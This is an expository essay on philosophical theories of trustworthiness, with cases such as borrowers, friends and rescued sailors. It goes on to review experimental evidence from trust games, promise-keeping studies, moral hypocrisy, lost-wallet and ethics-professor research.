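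2. **Degrees of trustworthiness.** The closer someone comes to that maximum, the more trustworthy they are to do the thing.
3. **Outright trustworthiness.** It is true in a context to call someone trustworthy to do the thing if and only if they come close enough to the maximum to pass a threshold, which the context sets.

A person's disposition to meet an obligation is stronger the more likely they are to meet it in suitable conditions. For example, George usually washes the dishes when it is his job, but may not when the Eurovision final is on or when he is about to finish a book. Ann may also skip them for Eurovision, but never for a book, so she is more trustworthy about the dishes. If each has to wash up every night for a year, both skip the Eurovision night, and George also skips 25 nights for books, George does his duty on about 93% of nights and Ann on more than 99%. Both would pass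 a threshold of 90%, which might be reasonable for teenagers helping at home. A restaurant that employed them might want 98%, which only Ann would meet.

Simion and Kelp extend the account to institutions and to artefacts such as AI systems, whose obligations they derive from their functions.

The definitions concern a particular kind of act, so someone can be trustworthy about washing dishes but not about money. According to Simion and Kelp, whether a person is trustworthy in general depends on how many relevant things they are trustworthy about and how strongly they are disposed to do each. They also think that, except trivially, a person can be trustworthy to do something only if they are obliged to do it. For example, a colleague who regularly brings too much lunch to work is not trustworthy to provide leftovers, because they have no obligation to provide them.

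Motives matter indirectly on this account. Suppose a borrower always repays when other people would hear about a default and never repays otherwise, and only one in twenty of her loans is secret. Her disposition to repay loans has a strength of 95%, but her disposition to repay secret loans has a strength of zero. Both figures are correct under the definitions, but a lender who does not know why she repays may assume that the 95% figure applies to secret loans.

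It is also unclear how much of the strength has to come from the person. Simion and Willard-Kyle imagine entrusting a dog to George, who looks after it only because his parents go to great lengths to make sure he does. They say he is not trustworthy about the dog, even though the dog is safe as long as his parents keep this up. If his parents' efforts don't count towards the strength of George's disposition, someone might ask why a village's gossip should count towards the strength of a borrower's. One answer is that the borrower's fear of gossip is at least her own state of mind, but this makes her psychology more important than the definitions suggest.

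### Goodwill, integrity and a sense of obligation

Most accounts that require a motive start from Baier's account of trust as reliance on another person's goodwill. She does not count relying only on people's fear, anger or dependable habits as trust. Simion and Kelp infer that, for her, a trustworthy person fulfils commitments out of goodwill towards the truster. But according to Yonatan Shemmer (2025), in *The Difficult Choices of Trustworthy People*, Baier thinks that no single type of motive is necessary, provided that the motives for keeping trust override those for breaking it. Bennett agrees that goodwill was only one of the motives she allowed, and attributes the stricter view to Karen Jones's early work.

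The goodwill requirement is hard to state. If goodwill means friendly feeling, the requirement excludes too many people, since patients trust doctors who are not their friends. McLeod points out that kindness can even get in the way of being trustworthy, because a kind doctor may put off giving a patient bad news that he trusts her to report. But if goodwill also covers honesty, conscientiousness and integrity, the word becomes, as Jones later admitted, a catch-all for any good motive, whether or not that motive concerns the truster.

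McLeod proposes moral integrity instead, which she defines as doing what one thinks is morally right. But integrity alone would not reassure a rich lender if the friend borrowing the money sincerely believed that debts to rich people are void. Bennett reports that McLeod therefore adds a condition that the truster expects the other person's moral outlook to be similar enough to their own. On this view, a borrower with strange principles is a bad risk because they do not recognise the duty to repay, and so is an unprincipled borrower, who may recognise the duty and still not repay.

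Philip Nickel gives obligation a more direct role. As Bennett describes his view, a truster must believe that the other person has a moral obligation to do what they are trusted to do and will be motivated by it. Being trustworthy in this sense would mean being moved by one's obligations, so a borrower who repays only because she likes the lender would not qualify. Internalists and externalists disagree about this step from obligation to motivation.

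Nickel has since become more sympathetic to broad accounts. In *Being Pragmatic about Trust* (2017), he imagines that Francesca sends George $20 in a trust game. She expects him to return part of the proceeds because he thinks she is his enemy and likes to keep his enemies close. Most philosophers would deny that she trusts him. Nickel replies that social scientists use trust to explain how cooperation begins, and that cooperation based on an expectation like Francesca's can be just as stable as cooperation based on optimism about goodwill. If so, a definition of trust that excludes reasons like hers makes the concept less useful for explaining cooperation.

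### Responding to someone who is counting on you

Jones also asks what the concepts are useful for, but reaches a different conclusion about trustworthiness. In *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, she criticises accounts on which any motive will do as long as it leads people to do what they are relied on to do. She argues that people who act from fear, habit, vanity or love have nothing in common except that they tend to do it, so calling them trustworthy explains nothing and does not help us make more people trustworthy. Her criticism is less damaging to Simion and Kelp, who can say that trustworthy people all fulfil their obligations. But it does raise a problem for anyone who wants to encourage trustworthiness, since what makes a frightened person pay may have the opposite effect on a conscientious one.

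Jones thinks we need the concept because people, unlike rivers or clocks, can notice that others depend on them and take this into account. She defines what she calls basic trustworthiness as a relation between two people in a particular area, or domain. Beth is trustworthy towards Amir in a domain if and only if

- she is competent in that domain, and
- if Amir were counting on her there, she would treat that fact as a compelling reason to act.

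A compelling reason is one that other reasons do not easily outweigh, though an emergency could. Beth may act out of routine and think about Amir's reliance only when something tempts her to do otherwise. She also has to recognize when people are counting on her, and for what, so that she neither keeps letting them down nor interferes when they aren't relying on her.

Many motives are compatible with this definition. Friendship might make Beth treat Amir's reliance as a reason, and so might conscientiousness like that of a good doctor or teacher. According to Jones, fear cannot. A frightened borrower keeps track of what the lender expects, but only to avoid punishment. If she learned that he would never find out if she let him down, his reliance would no longer matter to her. Jones makes the same objection to self-interest, using Hardin's own example of Trifonov and the colonel.

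Jones's definition does not include the obligation to repay. Amir can count on Beth for something she does not owe him. Beth may also owe him money that he has long since stopped counting on. If the debt itself does not move her to repay, she may then leave it unpaid and still be trustworthy in this sense. In *Trust and Testimony*, Nickel (2012) disputes the corresponding claim about trust, arguing that trusters need not expect others to respond to their reliance.

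Jones also describes "rich" trustworthiness, in which a person reliably signals what others can count on them for. A newcomer who would never cheat anyone might have only basic trustworthiness, because nobody in town knows how to read her conduct. This can be her fault, but prejudice may also keep others from recognising honest signals.

Potter's notion of full trustworthiness is more demanding than Jones's definition. Potter regards it as a virtue, so people can count on someone who has it "as a matter of the sort of person he or she is". Beth could meet Jones's definition in her dealings with Amir alone and still lack this virtue.

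### Bennett's argument against moral motives

Bennett argues that expecting someone to act from moral motives is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting them. This bears on trustworthiness because people deserve trust only if they have whatever motives we properly expect of them when we trust them.

To show that moral motives are unnecessary, Bennett borrows two examples from Amy Mullin. We may trust a regular chess partner to play properly and avoid carelessness, or trust an adversary to be pleasant in front of mutual acquaintances. Neither requires a view of the person's moral character. Accounts based on obligation can explain these cases as responses to the rules of chess or of civility, so Bennett adds a third example. A conference organiser may trust a colleague to do a good job, including things that no duty requires, such as preparing thoughtful introductions for the speakers.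 The organiser may withdraw this trust if the colleague does only the minimum.

Bennett's argument that moral motives are insufficient depends on an example about two close friends, Andrea and Ben. Andrea spends a year abroad. When she comes back, Ben's tastes have changed, he no longer laughs at her jokes, and he gradually stops accepting her invitations. He has tried to save the friendship and has been honest and kind about its ending. Andrea had trusted him to remain her friend, and he has not, but he has done nothing wrong. Bennett says that Ben owed her time and care while they were friends but never owed her his friendship.

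Bennett concludes that when we trust people, we expect one of their commitments to motivate them. He distinguishes normative commitments, such as promises, which bind people whatever they feel, from psychological commitments, which are attachments to a person, project or value that give someone reasons to act. Ben's commitment to Andrea was psychological, and it could fade. Bennett leaves open whether relying on someone's response to a promise is trust. We often ask for a promise because we do not trust the person.

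Some readers may object that Ben disappointed a prediction rather than Andrea's trust, because she expected him to stay fond of her and people cannot guarantee fondness. Bennett replies that close friends do not put a time limit on their trust, and plan their lives around its continuing. This seems true of friends, but it makes trust depend on matters the trusted person may not control. His account also has an odd result for Kant's neighbours. If they rely on his walk because they think he has a compulsion, Bennett says they are merely relying on him, but if they think he values routine and acts on that value, they may be trusting him. To exclude confidence tricksters, Bennett later adds that the truster must share the commitment. A neighbour who also valued Kant's routine would then trust him to take his walk, although he would not betray her by staying in bed.

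### Honest thieves and cold helpers

Honour among thieves is a problem for accounts that link trustworthiness to morality. A professional thief who always delivers stolen goods on the agreed day seems trustworthy to his clients. Hawley can accept this because the thief keeps his commitments, and Jones can accept it because a thief can respond to people who count on him. Simion and Willard-Kyle accept it by allowing that obligations need not be ethical. Accounts that require moral motives can also partly accommodate such cases. As Bennett points out, someone might rely on an accomplice's fidelity while believing that the crime is wrong. Nickel holds that thieves can regard each other as obliged, and feel betrayed, without thinking that the obligation has any moral basis.

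A drawback of allowing obligations that are not ethical is that, if the customs of a criminal gang can create them, a person can be fully trustworthy in Simion and Kelp's sense while doing the opposite of what they morally ought to do. On their definition, trustworthiness is then a matter of how reliably people follow whatever norms apply to them. This makes no difference in the loan example, because the borrower's moral duty and the ordinary norm about debts require the same act.

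Someone who does her duty coldly raises a different problem. Suppose Martha has promised to drive a sick neighbour to hospital every week. She has come to dislike him, but she never misses a week, because she promised and knows he has no other way to get there. Hawley, Simion and Kelp would consider her trustworthy. McLeod and Nickel would too, because she acts from integrity and a sense of obligation. Kant would admire her, as he admires the grieving man who still helps others. On Jones's account, Martha is trustworthy if the neighbour's need for the lift counts with her as a strong reason. Jones remarks that she can be relied on herself, even on mornings when she is snarling at the whole world.

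Only an account that requires warm feeling would exclude Martha, which seems a good reason to reject that account. But her coldness would matter if the neighbour were counting on something other than a lift. Bennett observes that Andrea would not be satisfied if Ben came to dinner merely to avoid disappointing her, because she wants him to come as a friend. Martha's neighbour could likewise feel let down if he had thought of her as a friend, even though he reached every appointment. Whether the motive matters depends on whether the truster was counting only on an act or also on an attitude, such as the friendship Andrea expected or the respect the employees in McLeod's example expected from their employer.

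### Sailors whom the rescuers left in the water

Kirton uses a wartime rescue to argue that commitments do not explain the feeling of betrayal. The account comes from Judith Herman's *Trauma and Recovery*, which draws on Abram Kardiner's psychotherapy with a navy veteran. The veteran's ship had sunk, and he and others had been in the water for about twelve hours when a destroyer arrived. Its crew took the officers off the lifeboats first. The eight or nine men clinging to his raft waited another six or seven hours for help, and some of the men in the water drowned. Herman writes that the rescuers' disregard for his life traumatized him more than the enemy attack or the terror of death.

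According to Kirton, the rescuers were following a procedure that the veteran understood and that his own side had committed itself to. So on Hawley's account no commitment had been broken, yet he vividly felt betrayed. Kirton explains this feeling by our need to matter to other people for our own sake. The veteran had found out that his own side regarded him as expendable.

Kirton's evidence that the veteran accepted the procedure is weaker than he suggests. In the passage he quotes, Herman says that the therapist, Kardiner, accepted it as part of normal military order, but she does not say that the veteran did. A defender of Hawley could reply that the navy had an implicit commitment to save its men and broke it by leaving them in the water for hours. Kirton thinks this reply invents a commitment just because the veteran trusted his rescuers. He also distinguishes feeling betrayed from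 being betrayed, and accepts that the rescuers may not be to blame. His case therefore threatens Hawley's explanation of what trusters feel more than her account of what makes people trustworthy.

This case is harder for Simion and Kelp, because their verdict depends on what the rescuers were obliged to do. If the rescuers were obliged to follow the procedure, their obedience made them highly trustworthy. If they were obliged to save those in the greatest danger first, the same obedience made them fail, because the officers in the lifeboats were already relatively safe. The three definitions don't settle which obligation they had. *Betraying Trust* suggests that trust can itself create an obligation to the person who trusts. If so, the men on the raft may have had a claim that the rescuers' orders did not cancel.

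On Jones's account, whether the rescuers were trustworthy depends on how they thought about the men. They might have treated the men's dependence as a compelling reason to help but judged that something more urgent, such as the danger of a further attack, outweighed it. Or they might have given it no weight because they had their orders. The men would have spent the same hours in the water either way, but the rescuers would have been untrustworthy towards them only in the second case. This is why a survivor would naturally ask what the rescuers were thinking as well as what the rules were.

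### When two people count on the same person

Jones imagines a spy who has infiltrated the command of a genocidal enemy. The enemy is counting on the spy to advance its cause, and a liberation army is counting on the spy to stop it, so the spy can't satisfy both. Since Jones defines trustworthiness as a relation to a particular person, she can say that the spy is trustworthy towards the army and untrustworthy towards the enemy.

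She uses the case to argue against Potter that trustworthiness is not a virtue. Justice can require us to lie, or to let down someone who is counting on us. But it makes no sense to say that honesty requires us to lie, while it does make sense to say that trustworthiness towards one person requires us to let another down. Something that can require its own opposite does not look like a virtue. Potter has a possible answer, because she defines the virtue as responding to trust in appropriate ways, given one's relationships and other virtues such as justice. The appropriate response to a genocidal commander's trust may be to exploit it. On this definition trustworthiness can still be a virtue, but we can know that someone is trustworthy in Potter's sense without knowing that they will do what we are trusting them to do.

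In more ordinary cases, the trustee often creates the conflict. Suppose that a borrower has £100 and promises £100 to each of two lenders on the same day. Hawley would say that she went wrong in making the second promise, because she took on more than she could do. Simion and Kelp would say that she leaves one obligation unfulfilled, whichever lender she pays. On Jones's account, she might treat both lenders' reliance on her as a compelling reason to pay and still leave one unpaid. She would have an excuse if a thief had stolen another £100 from her that morning, but not if she had never had it.

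### When the instructions run out

Shemmer argues that all these accounts leave out something important. Trusters cannot foresee everything, so trustees sometimes have to decide what to do in circumstances their instructions do not cover. He begins with a babysitter who has agreed to look after a friend's baby for two hours and then has to catch a train to an important meeting. The parents do not return on time. The sitter could miss the meeting, leave the baby with a new neighbour or take her on the train. Telling the sitter to fulfil her obligations or show goodwill would rule out some choices, such as abandoning the baby, but would not settle which of the three options is trustworthy.

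Shemmer considers five principles for such situations and rejects four.

| Principle | Shemmer's case against it |
|---|---|
| Any choice is as trustworthy as any other. | A woman learns that the man to whom she was delivering an expensive bouquet has died, so she throws it away and goes to the cinema. |
| Complete as much of the task as possible. | The boss wants four pastries for four guests and the shop has three. Buying three would offend somebody. |
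| Do what morality requires. | A police car stops a hired killer from carrying out a murder. Morality requires him to report his employer. |
| Do what is best for the truster. | A sick woman asks for yogurt with 3% fat. Her friend can find only 5% and fat-free, and buys the fat-free, which she dislikes, because it is healthier. |

Shemmer argues that a trustee should do what the truster would have wanted, in pursuit of their original aim, if they had thought about the situation. This principle needs some refinement. A drunk guest who has given her host her car keys might demand them back at the end of the party, and might have said beforehand that she would want them. Shemmer therefore asks in which matters, if any, the truster would have wanted the trustee to follow the wishes of a more sensible version of themselves. Most people would want this when their lives were at stake, but few would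 want it in every matter. Someone who asks a friend to post a job application, for example, would not want the friend to shred it for the sake of a better career.

He also limits how much a truster can demand. Suppose someone agrees to deliver a parcel three miles away, then finds that the address is forty miles away. If she would have refused to drive forty miles when first asked, refusing now does not make her less trustworthy. Her hypothetical refusal must be rational given her own concerns, take into account later changes such as a broken leg, and not come from prejudice against the truster.

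Shemmer presents his principle as compatible with most accounts of motive, but some motives are more useful than others for following it. Someone who delivers parcels purely from habit has no guidance when the recipient has died. Someone who cares what the truster wants will at least ask what the truster would have wanted. That concern need not be moral, since someone who merely hopes for more business would ask the same question. Even someone who tries to do what the truster would have wanted may find it difficult, because it depends on guessing another person's wishes. A babysitter who guesses wrong may still have been perfectly trustworthy.

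### What a person who is bound may lack

The accounts differ on why someone who owes a debt might not be a trustworthy borrower. For example, two people might each owe £100. One always pays, but only because she fears the lender's brother. The other is fond of the lender and feels bound to pay, but is so disorganised that she forgets about half the time.

| Account | The frightened borrower | The forgetful borrower |
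|---|---|---|
| Hawley | Trustworthy, as long as she keeps paying | Leaves commitments unfulfilled |
| Simion and Kelp | Trustworthy, if fear makes her pay in enough of the relevant circumstances | Has a weak disposition |
| Goodwill, integrity or felt obligation | Has the wrong motive | Has a good motive but is not competent |
| Jones | Does not treat the lender's reliance as a reason | Is not competent, or does not respond strongly enough |
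| Potter | Pays because of the brother, not her character | Cannot be counted on to look after what others entrust to her |
| Bennett | Has no commitment that moves her to pay | Has the commitment but not the competence |

Some of the disagreement is about which ways of coming to pay a debt count towards trustworthiness. Suppose that a third borrower recognises her debts 95% of the time. When she recognises one, there is a 90% chance that it motivates her to pay. That motive outweighs her others 80% of the time, and when it does, she manages to pay 95% of the time. Multiplying these figures gives a 65% chance that she pays from a sense of duty. Suppose also that fear of gossip would make her pay in half of the remaining cases. Her overall chance of paying is then about 82%.

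Simion and Kelp would take the 82% as the strength of her disposition. On Nickel's earlier view, only the 65% would reflect trustworthiness, because in the other cases she pays for a reason unrelated to her obligation. An ordinary lender has little reason to care about the difference, but one whose loan is secret should expect about 65%, because the borrower will have no gossip to fear. A lender who cares only about the money therefore has a reason to ask about motives, but only to predict repayment, and any lasting motive would satisfy that lender.

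One account may not fit every case. Clark (2024) argues that trustworthiness takes many forms because people are vulnerable to each other in different ways. The cases support this view to some extent. A lender is vulnerable to losing money, and a borrower's steady disposition to repay protects the lender even if the motive behind it is unflattering. Andrea is vulnerable to losing Ben's friendship, and reliable behaviour from him could not make up for its absence. The sailors on the raft needed to be rescued, but the veteran apparently also needed to know that his own side cared whether anyone rescued them.

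## Experiments on whether people do what they owe

The borrower who pays 82% of the time is invented, but economists and psychologists have measured how often real people do what they owe. They usually give small sums of money to strangers who have no prospect of meeting again, so Hardin's encapsulated interest gives these people little reason to pay. Since the researchers see only the payment, they have to change a condition that affects one of the four steps from duty to act and see whether more or fewer people pay.

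### Money returned to strangers

Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe ran the standard one-off version of the trust game in 1995, with 32 pairs of participants. According to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, both members of an anonymous pair had $10. The sender could pass any part of their $10 to the partner, and the experimenters tripled the transfer before the partner chose how much to return. The experimenters could not link any decision to a person, so a partner could keep everything without harming their reputation.

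Thirty of the 32 senders passed something, and the average was $5.16. Of the 28 partners whose senders had passed more than $1, 12 returned a dollar or nothing. EconPort counts another 12 who returned more than their sender had passed, while *Reciprocal Motives* counts 11. Senders lost about 50 cents on average. The researchers then repeated the game with new participants, who first read a summary of the earlier results. This time 6 of 24 partners returned a dollar or nothing and senders gained $1.10 on average, though the improvement in repayments was only marginally significant.

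*Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. On average, partners returned about 37% of the money they held. If the experimenter triples the transfer, returning a third repays the sender, so senders roughly break even. Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, quote the economist Colin Camerer's similar conclusion that the return to trust is around zero. Partners returned less if they were students, if they played both roles or if the multiplier was lower. But *Trust games* reports no significant effect of hiding decisions from the experimenters, which suggests that wanting to impress the experimenters explains little of the repayment.

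It is unclear how many of the partners who kept the money had a duty to return any of it. They had made no promise, and someone who regards the transfer as a gift does not think there is anything to repay. If there was a duty, such a person failed at the first step, which is recognising it.

It is also uncertain why some receivers return money. In 2004 the economist James Cox compared the ordinary game with a version in which receivers got money without any decision by the sender. Receivers returned less in that version, and Cox took the difference to measure reciprocity, or how far people repay someone for having trusted them. *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity* (Drucker, Horn and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison online with American participants and found that receivers whose senders had made no choice did not return significantly less than the others. *Studying the Robustness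 of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects* (Mayo, McCabe and Krueger, 2020) had likewise replicated the senders' trust online but not the receivers' reciprocity. Money returned in a trust game may therefore come from ordinary generosity towards a person who has less, though the lack of a significant difference does not prove that nobody responds to being trusted. Money returned out of generosity would be poor evidence of trustworthiness in Jones's sense, which requires treating someone's reliance as a reason.

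### What a promise adds

A promise makes the duty much clearer. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, had students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, play a game in which player A chooses whether to enter a partnership with player B. If A stays out, both get $5. If A enters, B can either take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die, in which case A gets $12 unless the die comes up 1. If A gets nothing, A cannot tell whether B took the $14 or rolled a 1.

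In some sessions, B could first write A a message, and 67% of Bs then chose to roll, compared with 44% in sessions without messages. When the researchers raised the payment for staying out to $7, 49% rolled with messages and 25% without. They classified each message by whether it contained a promise or statement of intent. Of the 48 Bs who promised, 79% rolled, compared with 33% of the 43 who could have promised but did not.

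The gap between 79% and 33% exaggerates the effect of promising, because people who already mean to roll are more likely to say so. But promises do more than announce existing intentions, because the overall share of Bs who rolled rose from 34% to 57% across both versions when Bs could send promises. Messages from A to B had no such effect, with 39% of Bs rolling, so a trustee's own words seem to matter more than a truster's request. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a rerun in which the experimenters could not tell who had kept a promise, and its results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones.

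Charness and Dufwenberg explain the effect by guilt aversion. On their theory, people feel guilty when they leave others with less than those others expected to get. Let *p* be B's estimate of how confident A is that he will roll, and *g* his sensitivity to guilt. If A is certain that B will roll, she expects $10 on average, so B believes that she expects 10*p*. Taking the $14 costs him guilt worth 10*gp*, and he will roll if

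14 − 10*gp* < 10, or *gp* > 0.4.

Suppose *g* is 0.6. If B thinks A is 50% confident, *gp* is 0.3 and he takes the money. If his promise convinces him that she is now 80% confident, *gp* is 0.48 and he rolls. He need not care about promises as such, because his promise works by changing what he thinks she predicts he will do.

The results fit this theory in all five versions of the experiment, because Bs who rolled believed that As expected more of them than Bs who did not roll believed. But a person who intends to roll may assume that other people can foresee it. The belief would then result from the decision and could not explain it.

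### Keeping one's word and meeting expectations

In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, Vanberg (2008) separated the effect of having made a promise from the effect of the other person's expectations. He recruited 192 students in Jena, Germany, and had pairs exchange short messages before either knew who would decide. A computer then picked one of them, who could keep €14 and leave the other with nothing, or take €10 and give the other a five in six chance of €12. Most participants had promised to make the generous choice.

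The computer then gave the decider a new partner in half of the pairs. Deciders knew about the switch and could read the new partner's earlier conversation, but partners did not know, so those who had received a promise still expected it to be kept. If people keep promises only to avoid disappointing expectations, deciders should treat a partner who received a promise from someone else just as well as one to whom they made a promise themselves. The results for deciders who had made a promise were as follows.

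| Whom the decider faced | Made the generous choice | How strongly she thought the partner expected it (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| The person she had promised | 73% | 0.80 |
| A new partner, promised by someone else | 54% | 0.76 |
| A new partner who had received no promise | 52% | 0.62 |

The difference between 73% and 54% was statistically significant, although deciders attributed nearly the same expectations to both partners. The last two rows are even harder to explain by guilt aversion, because deciders behaved almost identically despite knowing that more was expected of them in one case. Vanberg concludes that people prefer to keep their own word. In terms of the four steps, he held recognition of the partner's hopes roughly constant and varied whether the decider had a duty of her own. This changed how many deciders were moved enough to act.

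These results also count against Hardin's argument from Beth, Amir and Carl. Vanberg's deciders treated the person they had promised better than a stranger in the same position, though they would meet neither again. People can therefore favour one person over another without valuing a continuing relationship.

Vanberg may not have tested promises in the strict sense. Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa (2020), in *Promises and Partner-Switch*, argue that he tested informal agreements. Either member of a pair could become the decider, so "I'll roll if you will" made sense, whereas a borrower's promise binds only the borrower. Vanberg's main point stands, since people who keep their own agreements but not other people's are still responding to an obligation. His results are also consistent with people keeping promises to avoid guilt, as he notes, provided that the guilt comes from breaking their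 word.

### How many people keep a promise, and how many others expect to

A third line of work comes closer to the secret loan. In *Most People Keep Their Word Rather Than Their Money*, Woike and Kanngiesser (2019) offered American online workers a choice between 5 cents with no conditions and 15 cents if they promised to give 5 back. Promising was more profitable whether people intended to keep the promise or break it. After some unrelated tasks, the researchers reminded those who had taken the 15 cents of their promise and asked how much they wanted to return, adding that there would be no penalty whatever they chose.

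Of those who typed "I promise", 95% gave the money back, and so did 94% of those who clicked on a ready-made promise. When the researchers asked people to return the 5 cents but didn't use the word "promise", 74% did. When people were only given the option of returning it, 33% did. The promise had a larger effect here than in Vanberg's experiment, probably because half of his deciders were willing to be generous to a fellow student anyway, while few workers see any reason to give money to a researcher.

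The success of the ready-made promise conflicts with an earlier finding. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) replaced free messages with one standard sentence that participants could choose to send, and people behaved much as if they could send no messages. Woike and Kanngiesser point out that the earlier samples were much smaller and that the groups with free and standard messages took part at different times. Another difference is that Woike and Kanngiesser's workers had to promise in order to get the larger sum, so the promise was part of a bargain.

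A follow-up with 1,001 workers removed the reminder and let half of them hide whether they had broken a promise. These workers silently picked a digit from 0 to 9, then saw a random one, and were to return nothing if the two matched. Anyone who returned nothing could therefore claim a match. Overall, 58% paid when their choice was visible and 52% when it was hidden. Matches alone, expected for about one worker in ten, would account for a drop of about 6 points, so hardly anyone seems to have cheated. In this follow-up, 73% of the workers who had promised paid, compared with 34% of the others. Removing the reminder and the other changes may have reduced promise-keeping somewhat, but the promise still doubled the rate of payment.

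Hardin thought that moral commitment was a much less common basis for trust than encapsulated interest. In these experiments most people kept a promise to a stranger that they could have broken without penalty, so his claim looks too pessimistic, at least for small sums. When Woike and Kanngiesser raised the amount to return from 10 cents to $1, repayment fell from 98% to 89%. They regard that drop as negligible and cite a study of larger stakes that also found no effect. But nobody can sensibly extend results for a dollar to a borrower who owes £10,000 and is about to lose her house.

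The workers' explanations suggest that duty motivated those who kept their promises. Most of them mentioned norms or the agreement they had made, and one wrote that, with rare exceptions, an agreement "ought to be binding regardless of the circumstances". Those who broke a promise tended to say that they saw no reason to pay, that nobody enforced the promise or that their work had earned them the money. People are not always right about their own motives, as Kant warned, and duty is a flattering explanation for someone who has just paid. Still, the explanations agree with Vanberg's results, which do not rely on self-reports.

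Other people did not foresee this honesty. Woike and Kanngiesser paid a separate group to guess the repayment rates as accurately as they could. Their guesses were close when there had been no promise (30% against an actual 33%) but far too low when there had been one (58% against 95%). A much larger experiment suggests that people underestimate one another more widely. *Homo cooperans* (2026) covers 101,123 people in 125 countries, who could each cooperate with an anonymous compatriot at some cost to themselves. The Optimist Daily's *Today's Solutions* (2026) reports that 69% cooperated, while participants guessed that 47% of their fellow citizens would. Nobody in that experiment had promised anything, so it measures a general willingness to cooperate, not whether people do what they owe.

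### Avoiding a duty without openly refusing it

Some people take trouble to look fair, to themselves as well as to others, and still get what they want. The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues demonstrated this in a 1997 paper on what they called moral hypocrisy. Each participant had to assign one task to themselves and another to a second participant, who did not exist. One task earned raffle tickets, and the other was dull and earned nothing. The researchers gave participants a coin and told them that most people thought it fairest to give both people an equal chance, for example by flipping the coin.

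Ten of the 20 participants flipped the coin. Nine of them got the better task, as did nine of the ten who did not flip. Ten flips of a fair coin would favour the flipper nine or more times only about 1% of the time, so some participants probably flipped again or decided afterwards what heads meant. Those who flipped still rated their own conduct as more moral than those who did not flip rated theirs.

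These participants recognised what was fair and were motivated enough to flip the coin. They failed at the third step, when the coin went against them and their wish for the better task prevailed. In a later version, the researchers put a mirror in front of the participants, and those who flipped the coin then assigned the tasks fairly. One interpretation is that people find it harder to ignore the gap between their standards and their behaviour while looking at themselves. The groups were small, so the exact rates matter less than the pattern, which Batson's team found repeatedly.

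The economists Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang found that people can also fail at the first step. In the basic version of the experiment in their 2007 paper, *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, participants could choose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 for each. About three-quarters chose the equal split. In another version, participants still saw that one option paid them $6 and the other $5, but the stranger's payments were hidden. A coin toss had determined which option paid the stranger more, and participants could find out which by clicking, for free.

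About 44% did not click to see the hidden payments. When those payments were the same as in the simple choice, fewer than four in ten participants chose the equal split. Many people who act fairly when they know the consequences apparently prefer not to know them. A 2023 review by Linh Vu and colleagues pooled experiments of this kind with more than 6,000 participants. It found that people avoided free information roughly 40% of the time, and that this reduced altruistic behavior by about 16 percentage points.

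This resembles a borrower who leaves the lender's messages unopened. It fits the internalist's worry about people who would rather not recognise a debt, though externalists can explain it too, by supposing that most people want to see themselves as decent. Either way, a truster should be careful about evidence from situations in which the duty was impossible to miss, because a friend who always pays when the lender hands her a bill may never work out for herself what she owes.

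### Lost wallets

People in laboratory experiments know they are being studied. Alain Cohn and colleagues avoided this in *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (*Science*, 2019). Their assistants handed in more than 17,000 wallets at banks, hotels, museums, post offices and similar places in 355 cities in 40 countries. Each time, the assistant told an employee that he had found the wallet in the street, asked the employee to take care of it and left. The wallets were transparent and held a key, a shopping list and business cards with the owner's email address. Some also held the equivalent of about $13.

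Employees contacted the owner of 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with it. In the United States, Britain and Poland, Cohn and colleagues also tried wallets with about $94, and the rate was 46% without money, 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger. Members of the public they surveyed had predicted that the rate would fall as the sum grew. Employees were also about nine percentage points more likely to report a wallet with a key in it, which suggests that some of them cared about the owner, since a key is valuable to nobody else. Cohn and colleagues think that people also dislike seeing themselves as thieves, and that keeping a wallet feels more like theft the more money it contains.

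Even without a continuing relationship with the owner, the employees were more honest when they had more to gain from keeping the wallet. This is a problem for any theory on which people are honest only until dishonesty pays. In Hardin's repeated exchanges, for example, Y has more reason to cheat as the stakes rise. A larger sum may have made the duty more obvious to some employees, which would have helped at the first step, and may have strengthened the motive of others. An employee who meant to write but never did failed at the fourth step, and the researchers could not distinguish that employee from a thief, which matters when comparing countries. Qian Yang and colleagues repeated the study in ten Chinese cities in 2023 and found that many employees who sent no email had kept the wallet safe for its owner to collect.

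### Professors of ethics

If recognising duties more clearly made people more likely to do them, we might expect ethicists to behave well. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed several hundred academics in five American states to compare ethicists with other philosophers and with professors in other fields. They asked about behaviour such as voting, replying to students, giving to charity and keeping in touch with one's mother, and checked some answers against records or direct tests.

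The clearest contrast was over eating meat. Sixty per cent of ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, which was not detectably different from the 33% of other philosophers and 45% of other professors who said so. The researchers also sent emails that appeared to come from students, and all three groups answered about 60% of them. Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists there also behaved no better on most matters, except that they held stricter views on vegetarianism and reported acting on them.

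The study is the most direct test of the connection between the first step and the later ones, and it found little connection. This does not refute internalism, which requires only some motivation, since ethicists may feel motivation that they don't act on. Most of the data are self-reported, and the professors may have differed in ways that hide an effect. For example, people who find it hard to be good may be drawn to ethics. Still, the study gives a lender little reason to think a friend is more likely to repay because she has thought carefully about the morality of debt.

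### Circumstances and character

A promise, a mirror and a key all changed how people behaved. Situationist philosophers such as John Doris and Gilbert Harman conclude from findings like these that features of the situation, often trivial ones, predict conduct better than character does, and that traits such as honesty or compassion are very rare. D'Cruz (2015), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Moral Consequence of Consistency*, lists the experiments they usually cite. People who had just found a dime were 22 times as likely to help a stranger pick up dropped papers. People in a hurry were six times less likely to help someone in distress, and the noise of a lawn mower made people five times less likely to help an injured man.

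The evidence is weaker than this list suggests. The dime experiment involved 41 people, and two attempts to repeat it in the 1970s did not find the effect. The experiments measure a single act by each person, so they show that circumstances matter a great deal, but they cannot show whether the same people would have been more helpful than others over many occasions.

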